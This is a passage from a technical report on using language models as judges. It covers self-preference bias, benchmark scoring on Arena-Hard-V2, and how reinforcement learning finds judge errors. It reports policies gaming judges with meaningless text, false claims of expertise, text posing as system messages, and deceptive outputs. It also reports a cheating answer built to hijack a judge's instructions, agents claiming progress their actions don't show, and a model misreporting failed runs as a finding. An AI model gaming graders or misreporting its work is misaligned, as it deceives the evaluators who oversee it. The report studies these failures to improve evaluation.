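If the other models place an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it places it third, D is 1.2. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. This average slightly overstates the bias, because a judge that moves its own answer up has to move others down. If every judge did this to the same degree, each would be raising its own answer by about 1.07 places.

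A model that judges its own answers may favor them because they match its beliefs as well as because their style is familiar. For example, a model that is mistaken about a medical treatment could include the mistake in its answer and then approve that answer as judge. Either cause would make the score it gives itself too high.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 2026) tested 20 models for bias toward their own answers, using pairs of answers that were about equally good. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such pairs, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't involve its answers. To exclude judges that were guessing, they required each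 one to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with an obvious winner.

More capable models were often no less biased, and on some measures of capability they were more biased, so a developer can't assume that a stronger judge will be fairer to its competitors. The estimates for individual models are less certain, because the two scoring models' grades for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. Three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample.

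The preference may extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that handle images as well as text, and found favouritism within the family in 9 of 12 pairings between different Qwen models. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives at least 9 heads about 7% of the time, so this is only suggestive. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a less visible source of bias called preference leakage. When a developer trains a new model on text from an older one, the new model picks up the older model's style, and a judge related to the older model then rewards that style. Outsiders can rarely check for this because most companies don't disclose their training data.

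### Preference for stories by reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that judges can favour the writing of reasoning models even when they see no reasoning. The researchers collected 60 pairs of short stories, each with one by a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one by a non-reasoning model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students of English or psychology chose the story they preferred in each pair. A panel built from Llama and Qwen models scored each story separately on qualities such as empathy and engagement, and the story with the higher average score won.

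The judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. In the DeepSeek pairs, the judges chose R1's story in 19 of 20, but readers gave it only 42.9% of their votes.

These percentages make the judges' preference look stronger than it was. Their scores for the two stories differed by an average of only 0.41 on a five-point scale, but the difference was consistent enough to decide nearly every pair the same way. The judges were nearly unanimous even though the readers hardly agreed with one another (alpha was 0.07) and so gave no clear verdict for the judges to match.

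Sentence length may be part of the reason. The judges tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But sentence length hardly differed between the DeepSeek models. Most of the judges were older Llama models, so the study doesn't show that reasoning judges in particular favour reasoning models. The same panel's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings of earlier stories, which shows the limits of validating judges on old outputs.

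### Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

If a judge's reasons explain its verdict, changing an irrelevant label should not change either. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this with five small open models. They had one model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then told the judge that one came from a language model and the other from older software. They sometimes swapped the labels, and later told the judge the correct ones.

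Between 76% and 85% of verdicts changed after the correction, although the summaries stayed the same. Even when a false label didn't change the verdict, the explanation usually changed a great deal. Two of the judges often repeated the label in their explanations, while the other three rarely did. The reported size of the change in wording is hard to believe, since it implies that explanations of the same pair had almost opposite meanings. But the finding that the verdicts were unstable doesn't depend on that measure.

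The summaries were also equally good by design, which makes a change of verdict more likely than if one were clearly better. The correct verdict was a tie, but these judges almost never gave one.

The study didn't include reasoning models, whose chains of thought come before the verdict and may influence it. Wang, Tang and colleagues read the reasoning of two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found examples where the models presented the inserted arguments almost word for word as their own. A chain of thought can therefore influence a verdict and still misrepresent where an argument came from. It may also omit an influence, and Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models often didn't mention hints that had changed their answers. These findings, and the earlier one that right verdicts often come with flawed critiques, are good reason to check a judge's explanation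 rather than assume it records why the judge decided as it did.

### Verdicts under challenge

A judge can give the same verdict when asked the same question twice and still change it when someone objects. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judge 100 pairs of answers. When they repeated the question, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When they argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed, rising to 74% when they said that experts disagreed.

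The judges had reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in every case, so their confidence didn't show which verdicts were likely to reverse. Where human labels were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from the human preference. After a reversal, the new explanation usually had little in common with the old one.

When the argument always opposes the judge's verdict, a changed verdict could mean that the argument persuaded the judge or that any objection would have unsettled it. In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to support without regard to the judge's verdict. About 19% of verdicts changed, but the judges moved towards the supported answer no more often than after a neutral request. An objection could therefore unsettle the judges, but it did not reliably steer them to a chosen answer.

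Neither judge was a reasoning model. Most evaluation systems ask for a single verdict, but the risk arises when people or other models can argue with the judge. A developer can avoid most of this risk by recording the first verdict and sending any appeal to a new judge that hasn't seen the argument.

### Remedies and their measured effects

In Soumik's tests on 400 MT-Bench pairs, judging each pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points. Combining this with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from the extra ties matching ties in the human labels. Swapping the order doesn't correct for biases about length or formatting, because these are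 the same in both orders.

**Hiding authorship** stops a label from swaying the judge, but doesn't remove self-preference. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues found the bias when the answers were anonymous, and it fell slightly, by 0.094 places, when they revealed each answer's author. Yang, Hu and colleagues had more success with scoring qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

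**Controlling for length.** A developer can fit a formula to the judge's verdicts that separates quality from length:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + β · d))

Here q is the difference in quality, d is the difference in length, and β is the strength of the judge's preference for length. Setting d to zero gives the win rate expected at equal length. If q is 0.4 and β · d is 0.5, the raw win rate is 71% and the corrected one is 60%. Google's RLAIF study made a correction of about this size to people's choices between summaries. Some leaderboards adjust for formatting as well. A correction can also remove credit for real quality, since some answers are longer because they are more complete.

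**Changing the instructions.** In tests by Wang, Lou and colleagues, warning the judge about biases improved results by up to 19% on preference pairs and up to 14% on factual questions. But Wang, Tang and colleagues found that asking reasoning judges to check themselves could lower their accuracy on preference pairs by as much as 8%.

Tapwal and colleagues had more success when they made the judge collect quotations first and then score from those alone. Only 5% to 22% of verdicts then changed when they corrected the labels, partly because the judge called more ties, which was the right verdict for those summaries. Asking judges to assess by criteria without first restricting them to a set of quotations didn't help, and made them more likely to reward padding.

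Averaging judges from several model families dilutes self-preference. If one judge in a panel of eight is the model that wrote the answer, a self-preference of 1.22 places moves the answer's average rank by only about 0.15. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. Soumik's judges came from four companies, and most strongly preferred markdown. In the story study, all five configurations of the judge favoured the reasoning models.

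**Bounding the bias.** Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee. They first measure how far a judge's scores move when an irrelevant feature changes:

Δ = √(average of ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖²)

Here f(D) is the list of scores for a batch of answers, and f(D′) is the list after a random change such as reformatting. They then pull the scores towards a central value and add random noise, so that the adjusted scores M satisfy

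P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, there is at most a 1% chance that another change of the same kind will move the adjusted scores by a total distance of more than 0.5. This requires Δ to be below about 0.035 after the scores have been pulled together. If Δ starts at 0.35, the method has to shrink the differences between scores to less than a tenth of their original size.

Shrinking reduces real differences as much as bias, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. The guarantee doesn't come from the noise, since the theorem sets a maximum amount of noise but no minimum. On a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts with four judges, two of them reasoning models, the adjusted rankings kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original ones. The original rankings contained the bias, so a high correlation doesn't show that the adjustment removed it.

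The guarantee also covers only the kinds of change the developer measured, on that batch of answers. Measuring Δ may be the most useful part of the method, because it shows when one model's small lead over another could be due to formatting alone.

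## Scoring a benchmark with a judge

A leaderboard usually shows each model's score and rank, but not how they were calculated from a judge's verdicts. On Arena-Hard-V2, which compares models' answers to difficult prompts, changing the calculation can move a model by several ranks.

### From a prompt to a rank

Arena-Hard-V2 measures how strongly an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. It has 500 hard prompts, split almost evenly between coding and maths, and 250 creative-writing prompts. The baseline is o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative ones.

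An AI model helped choose the questions for the benchmark's first version as well as mark the answers. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena and sorted them into 4,000 topics. They had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for specialist knowledge. They then discarded the low-scoring topics and drew two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics.

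To score a new model, an evaluator collects its answers and shows the judge each one beside the baseline's answer. The judge writes its own solution, then gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so the hard prompts produce 1,000 verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that the benchmark's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative.

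In the official scoring, as Yorke describes it, a strong verdict has three times the weight of a slight one, and each side gets half a win for a tie:

win rate = (3S + s + t/2) / (3S + s + t + l + 3L)

S and s are the numbers of strong and slight wins, t is the number of ties, and l and L are the numbers of slight and strong losses. Suppose a model has 100 strong wins, 380 slight wins, 120 ties, 200 slight losses and 200 strong losses. It wins more comparisons than it loses, 480 to 400, but its win rate is only 740/1,600, or 46%, because it has twice as many strong losses as strong wins.

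The official score also controls for style. It uses the same kind of formula as the length correction described earlier, with extra terms for markdown headings, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues tested the correction by telling Llama 3.1 70B to change its style, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Instruction to the model | Raw score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
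| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Avoid markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail raised the raw score by nine points, and the correction removed the whole gain. They conclude that nobody can game the corrected score through length or markdown. But the correction can be unfair. Telling the model to use markdown barely changed its raw score but lowered its corrected score by almost seven points. The formula estimates the effect of markdown from many models' answers, and that average can be wrong for any one model.

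Finally, the evaluator estimates the score's uncertainty by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing verdicts at random from the real ones, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. The range that contains 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The two verdicts on a prompt concern the same answers, so treating them as independent can make the interval too narrow. It is safer to draw whole prompts, keeping both verdicts together, as Yorke did.

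*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports results for hard prompts in which GPT-4.1 mini is ninth with 51.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth with 51.1, and o3-mini is twelfth with 50.0. The first two scores have margins of error of about two points either way. The baseline, o3-mini, has no margin because its score is 50 by definition. These results don't establish which of the three models is best.

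On the creative prompts, GPT-4.1 mini scored 50.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 75.7. Two models that tie on one half of the benchmark can therefore differ by over 25 points on the other, so an "Arena-Hard-V2 score" means little unless the report names the set of prompts.

### Agreement with human rankings

Li and colleagues compared the first version's ranking of 20 models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 98.6% when they controlled both rankings for style, and 94.9% when they controlled only the human one. The models ranged from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, so even a rough judge could have put most of them in order. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the judge can rank close competitors.

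The 98.6% figure also applies only to the prompts, baseline and judge that produced it. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on training methods, cites it for Arena-Hard-V2 but used GPT-4o as the judge and o1 as the baseline on the creative prompts, so the 2024 result is not evidence for that combination.

Other evaluations depart further from the official method. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has an "Arena Hard v2.0" rubric in which the judge marks a single answer out of ten for creativity, relevance and language, without comparing it to another model's answer. EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, offers the original Arena-Hard with a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the default judge and no style control. Because these scores have similar names, a reader could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between models.

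### Benchmarks with rubrics or reference answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores responses against rubrics instead of comparing them with a baseline model's responses. Doctors wrote a rubric for each of its 5,000 health conversations, giving each criterion positive or negative points. In the original release, GPT-4.1 judged which criteria a response met. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total of the positive points in the rubric.

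That formula differs from the rubric formula given earlier, which also rewards an answer for avoiding a fault. On the same headache rubric, with weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that lists the urgent symptoms but doesn't ask about medicines scores 5/8, or 0.63, where the earlier formula gave 0.7. Recommending an unsafe dose lowers the score to 0.38, where the earlier formula gave 0.5. An empty answer now gets 0, which makes the result easier to interpret.

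OpenAI tested the judge on individual criteria and reported an F1 score of 0.71 against doctors' decisions, similar to the doctors' agreement with one another. This score is not comparable to the Arena-Hard correlation, which tests the order of whole models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also uses expert-written guidance for long scientific tasks, but has a panel of models do the grading.

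Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, has a reference answer for each question. Scale AI, one of its makers, uses judges to compare each response with that answer, and the scoring code released in 2025 uses o3-mini as the judge. This task is much narrower than judging Arena-Hard, but even a low error rate matters if most answers are wrong. A judge that accepts 2% of wrong answers adds 1.8 points to the score of a model that is right 10% of the time, but only 0.4 points if the model is right 80% of the time.

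Some benchmarks combine scoring methods. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the creative-writing test in EQ-Bench uses Claude Sonnet both to mark answers against a rubric and to compare them in pairs. The test has only 32 prompts, so the chance error from the choice of prompts is about four times as large as it would be with 500, other things being equal.

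### What a different judge does to the ranking

Li and colleagues ranked the same 20 models with several judges and compared each ranking with the human one. They also counted the pairs of models whose confidence intervals didn't overlap:

| Judge | Correlation with the human ranking | Pairs of models separated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.2% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.0% | 83.7% |
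| Llama 3 70B | 70.5% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 96.5% | 89.5% |

The judges separated similar shares of the pairs, but two of them produced much less accurate rankings. Confidence intervals measure how much the score would vary with other prompts or other runs of the same judge, not whether the judge's preferences are right. GPT-4 Turbo also placed OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did, and Anthropic's lower. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes a writing benchmark that takes every baseline from companies other than the judge's to limit such favouritism.

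Yorke tested what happens to one model's score on Arena-Hard-V2. She kept GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to the 500 hard prompts fixed and changed only the judging. The usual judge was GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, and the outcome on each prompt was a win, a tie or a loss. Her scores use evenly spaced verdicts instead of the official triple weighting:

| Change | Size of the change in score | Prompts with a different outcome |
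|---|---|---|
| None (same judge run again) | about 1 point | 21.2% |
| Instructions that put accuracy first | 0.5 | 26.9% |
| Verdict without reasoning, and fewer instructions | 4.1 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 0.2 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge | 4.0 | 35.0% |

Running the same judge again changed a fifth of the outcomes, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Most changes were on close calls. The outcome changed on 43% of prompts where another run had produced an exact tie, compared with about 5% where it had produced a clear winner. Yorke chose two closely matched models, and results would probably be steadier for a less evenly matched pair.

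These small changes in score affected the rank. Under the official method, three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because several other models scored within about two points of it.

GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by four points when Claude was the judge. If an evaluator put that score into a table of scores given by GPT-4.1, the model could drop several places without having changed. Claude might also give lower scores to the models near GPT-4.1 mini in the table, in which case its true rank would be about the same. The evaluator can find out only by having Claude score the other models too.

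Gemini gave almost the same overall score as GPT-4.1 but a different outcome on more than a third of the prompts. These differences largely cancelled out for this model but may not for the next, so a match on one model isn't enough to treat two judges as interchangeable. Yorke ran Gemini with reasoning switched off, so this doesn't test how the official reasoning judge behaves.

GPT-4.1's verdicts were more repeatable when it didn't reason first. When run again, it changed 2% to 7% of outcomes under the four setups that asked for a verdict alone, compared with 18% to 21% under the four that had it reason first. But with the usual criteria, removing the instruction to reason, along with several other instructions, raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Yorke had no human labels for these answers, so the results don't show which verdicts were more accurate.

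For these reasons, scores from different versions of a judge belong in separate tables. An evaluator who wants to switch judges can keep the models' old answers and have the new judge score all of them. Li and colleagues put the cost of judging one model at about $20 in 2024, so judging 28 models would cost about $560 at that price. The evaluator should also save the old judge's verdicts, because its vendor may withdraw it and make the old scores impossible to reproduce.

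Changing the judge doesn't update the baseline. The last data update in LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection was in May 2025, and o3-mini dates from January of that year. As models improve, their win rates against an old baseline cluster near 100%. Suppose one model beats the baseline 95% of the time and another 97%. The ranking formula predicts that the second would beat the first 63% of the time, but the leaderboard shows this substantial lead as a gap of two percentage points.

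### When developers optimize for the benchmark

A benchmark can lose its value even if nobody trains on its prompts. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. A margin of error of 2.2 points either way implies a standard error of about 1.1. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 1.7 points. The developer can remove this advantage by testing the chosen version on new prompts.

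Training a model against a judge similar to the benchmark's creates a larger problem. If the two judges make the same mistakes, the benchmark score rises along with the reward and is no longer an independent check. One policy trained against a reasoning judge scored highly on Arena-Hard-V2 this way, by producing deceptive outputs. New prompts don't help, since the policy can use the same deception on them. A judge from another company may help, but judges from different companies share some biases, such as favoring markdown, so the developer also needs people to grade some of the answers.

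In 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* reported an extreme case in which a "model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could reach a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, another pairwise benchmark, and 83.0% on the original Arena-Hard. The researchers had designed the answer to interfere with how the judge read its instructions.

Arena-Hard's second version has new prompts, new baselines and a new official judge. These changes make the old result out of date, but they don't specifically prevent the attack. The judge still reads the answers as text alongside its instructions, and style control adjusts only for length and markdown. An evaluator can check for the weakness by including a few fixed answers that ignore the prompt, which should lose almost every comparison. Reading some of the answers behind a surprisingly high score would also expose the cheating.

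### Judging agents and real work

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges of AI agents can credit progress that an agent claims but its actions do not show. Checking the recorded state of the environment helps because the agent's description can't change it. For example, if the task was to issue a refund, a program can look for the refund in the payment records.

Much professional work leaves no such record of success, and some evaluators have people grade it. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standard it expects of its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a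 person had submitted it. Because a rubric gives credit for each part of a task, a model can meet most of the criteria and still produce work that an employer may not be able to use.

One error shows why this kind of work is hard to grade. GPT-6 Astra planned an experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge would have to work out how the experiment had gone wrong to see that the finding was false, and the final report alone might not contain enough information for that.

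Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Leading the index and meeting the employee standard involve different tasks as well as different graders, so the gap between them doesn't measure the error of AI judges. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often keep to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. To isolate the effect of the grader, Epoch would need to have an AI judge grade the same work with the same rubric, then compare its marks with the human ones.

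### What a benchmark report must disclose

Missing information often makes benchmarks hard to check. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to reach a verdict on the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

A report on a judged benchmark should give the judge's exact version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and reasoning settings, and the full instructions. Naming the judge as GPT-4.1 isn't enough, because Yorke's changes to that judge's instructions moved the score by up to four points. The report should also state which prompts and baseline answers the evaluator used, how the verdicts became a score, and which models went into any style correction. The correction can matter even when the prompts and baseline are the same. Arena-Hard's own published score for GPT-4.1 mini on the hard prompts is 48.6, compared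 with 51.3 in the results quoted earlier. The difference is within the margins of error, but it could look like progress to someone who didn't know the scores came from separate evaluations.

The report should include the results of at least one unchanged rerun, for the overall score and for individual prompts. Yorke recommends including the same results for a few alternative setups chosen in advance. The report should also cover how well this judge agrees with people on this kind of task, how many verdicts the scoring program couldn't read, and whether the developer used the benchmark, or a related judge, to train the model or choose between versions.

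Publishing the models' answers and the judge's raw verdicts lets other people check most of this. Yorke released the code and the judges' outputs for every run, including the 17,000 calls to GPT-4.1 in her main experiment. All but four of those calls returned a readable verdict. With those files, anyone can recalculate the scores under the official weighting or see which prompts changed from one run to the next.

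## How reinforcement learning finds a judge's errors

Reward hacking can turn a judge's rare mistake into a common one. How fast this happens depends on how often the policy gives the kind of answer that fools the judge, how often the judge accepts it and how strongly each acceptance changes the policy.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which trains a policy the same way it trains a judge, except that here the judge supplies the rewards. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each it rejects. An answer's advantage is again its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The larger the advantage, the more the update changes the probability of the answer's tokens, up to a limit. Lambert notes that comparing answers with one another saves the memory older methods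 need for a second network that predicts how well the policy should do on each prompt.

If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

| Answers accepted | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.54 | −1.62 |

(The earlier example of training a judge gave 0.58 for six out of eight. It divided by eight when working out the standard deviation, whereas this formula divides by seven, as common software does.)

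The calculation doesn't depend on whether an accepted answer is correct. Suppose all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong and the judge accepts one. That answer gets the full 2.47. If the judge makes the same mistake on an easy prompt, where it has also accepted five correct answers, the wrong answer gets only 0.54. The same error therefore pushes the policy about 4.6 times as strongly on the hard prompt.

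A trick that works only some of the time is also penalized more heavily on easy prompts, where a rejected answer loses 1.62 instead of 0.35. On average, a type of answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in the group. One that the judge accepts 60% of the time will spread on prompts where the judge accepts 20% of answers overall, and die out on prompts where it accepts 65%.

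### Overoptimization

Researchers had measured the general problem before AI judges became common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive for the number of measurements needed. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. As the small model's score rose, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, an effect the researchers called overoptimization.

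They described the large model's score with a formula for each way of optimizing. One way is to sample n answers and keep the one the small model likes best, and the other is reinforcement learning:

best of n: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

Here d measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The initial benefit depends on α, and β sets how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5.

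Larger reward models had a smaller β and so withstood more optimization. Policy size made little difference, though the researchers tried only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both policies reached their best true score at almost the same distance, and the small reward model overrated them by similar amounts.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how the useful amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. The attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

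√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Moving the policy further than log M supports brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well. However, it applies to reward models trained on a known set of comparisons, and a developer who simply prompts an existing model to act as judge has no such number to put in. Nor can either set of curves tell the developer which of the judge's errors the policy will find.

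### Which error the policy finds first

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that testing a judge alone is not enough to tell how well it will work in training. They trained policies on maths problems with two small reasoning judges, both of which compared answers with a reference. One was an ordinary reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other was the same model fine-tuned as a checker. They used each judge only for answers that a rule-based program had rejected. On a fixed test of such answers, the fine-tuned judge recognized 62% of the correct ones, compared with 49% for the original, and was also right more often when it accepted an answer.

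After about 450 iterations of training with the fine-tuned judge, the policy started to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. As a result, the judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the same policy fell. The policy never exploited the original judge, although that judge also accepted many such answers in tests. The researchers guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit it.

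Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simpler explanation. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure, the number of wrongly accepted answers of one type to expect in each step at the start of training:

exposure = N · p · f

N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

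Their training steps used 32 prompts with eight answers each, or 256 answers. In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's answers claimed to be correct on the strength of the writer's expertise, with no working. That makes about 5.5 answers per step, of which the judge accepted 61%, for an exposure of 3.3. Here is that pattern beside its rival, together with a second run that used the same judge:

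| Run | Pattern | Starting rate | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claim of expertise | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| First | Explanation with no content | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Second | Explanation with no content | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| Second | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

In both runs, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first, at step 60. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in the first run, and the starting rate alone would have predicted the wrong one in the second.

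These patterns were common only because the researchers had planted them. Among 174,760 answers from the original policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, only 19 showed any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03, and three runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with faulty ones. In the main experiment, about a quarter of the examples were faulty. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares so that every pattern appeared at every level.

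They then did 36 training runs with seven judges. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of them, meaning that wrong but accepted answers of one type rose by at least five percentage points on two tests in a row. The first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest starting rate in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest starting rate.

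The 12 runs shared three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs are more convincing because each had its own starting policy, with only two patterns planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the researchers recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in the broader task of telling exploited patterns from unexploited ones. In pairs containing one of each, taken from the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked the exploited pattern higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. A developer who can't sample the policy can therefore still learn a good deal from testing the judge.

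The study also included the two judges that had puzzled Huang and colleagues. When training began from the same policies and used hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. But it was more accurate on ordinary answers, by 97.9% to 93.3%. Fine-tuning had apparently taught it to recognize more correct answers but made it easier to fool with answers unlike its training examples. If so, the policy in the 2025 experiment wasn't necessarily too weak. It may have received too few acceptances from the original judge to learn from them.

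### Timing, hard prompts and later exploits

If a policy needs a roughly fixed number of acceptances to learn a trick, a trick with twice the exposure should take hold in half the time. Lyu and colleagues found nearly that. Their fit puts the onset of exploitation at about step

t ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

which gives step 82 for the claim of expertise. It took hold at step 60, and the other five runs with two patterns were also early, by 27% to 38%. The likely reason is that acceptances speed up as the policy learns the pattern, while exposure counts only the starting rate.

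In the main experiment, the policy exploited the judge only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their prompts, the policy exploited the judge on the hard prompts but not on the easy ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard prompts. The hard and easy sets also drew on their source datasets in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

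Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once most outputs in a group use it, the group's acceptance rate approaches the exploit's own, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can become more common. If the judge accepts the first exploit 61% of the time, a pattern that it accepts 90% of the time now has an advantage, provided the policy still produces it. In six runs a second pattern took hold later, each time with a higher false-positive rate than the first. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern.

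Other parts of the training set-up also affect when cheating takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on coding tasks, where the loopholes were in the automatic tests and no AI judge was involved. Cheating sometimes took longer to take over in policies that cheated more at the start. It took over sooner when training moved from easy prompts to hard ones, and when the policy wrote more answers to each prompt. The learning rate also changed the timing.

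There are two possible reasons why more answers could have this effect. If only one answer in a group of n is accepted, GRPO gives it an advantage of (n − 1)/√n, which is 3.75 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. A larger group is also more likely to contain a rare trick. A trick that appears in 0.5% of answers turns up at least once in 8% of groups of 16 and in 27% of groups of 64.

An exposure audit takes little compute, since Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 sampled answers for each starting policy and set of prompts, about 5% of what a training run generates. But it can only rank patterns that someone has already listed. Their evidence also comes from one small policy solving maths problems with whole-number answers, and a larger policy might find tricks outside the 14.

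### When the error is an ordinary wrong answer

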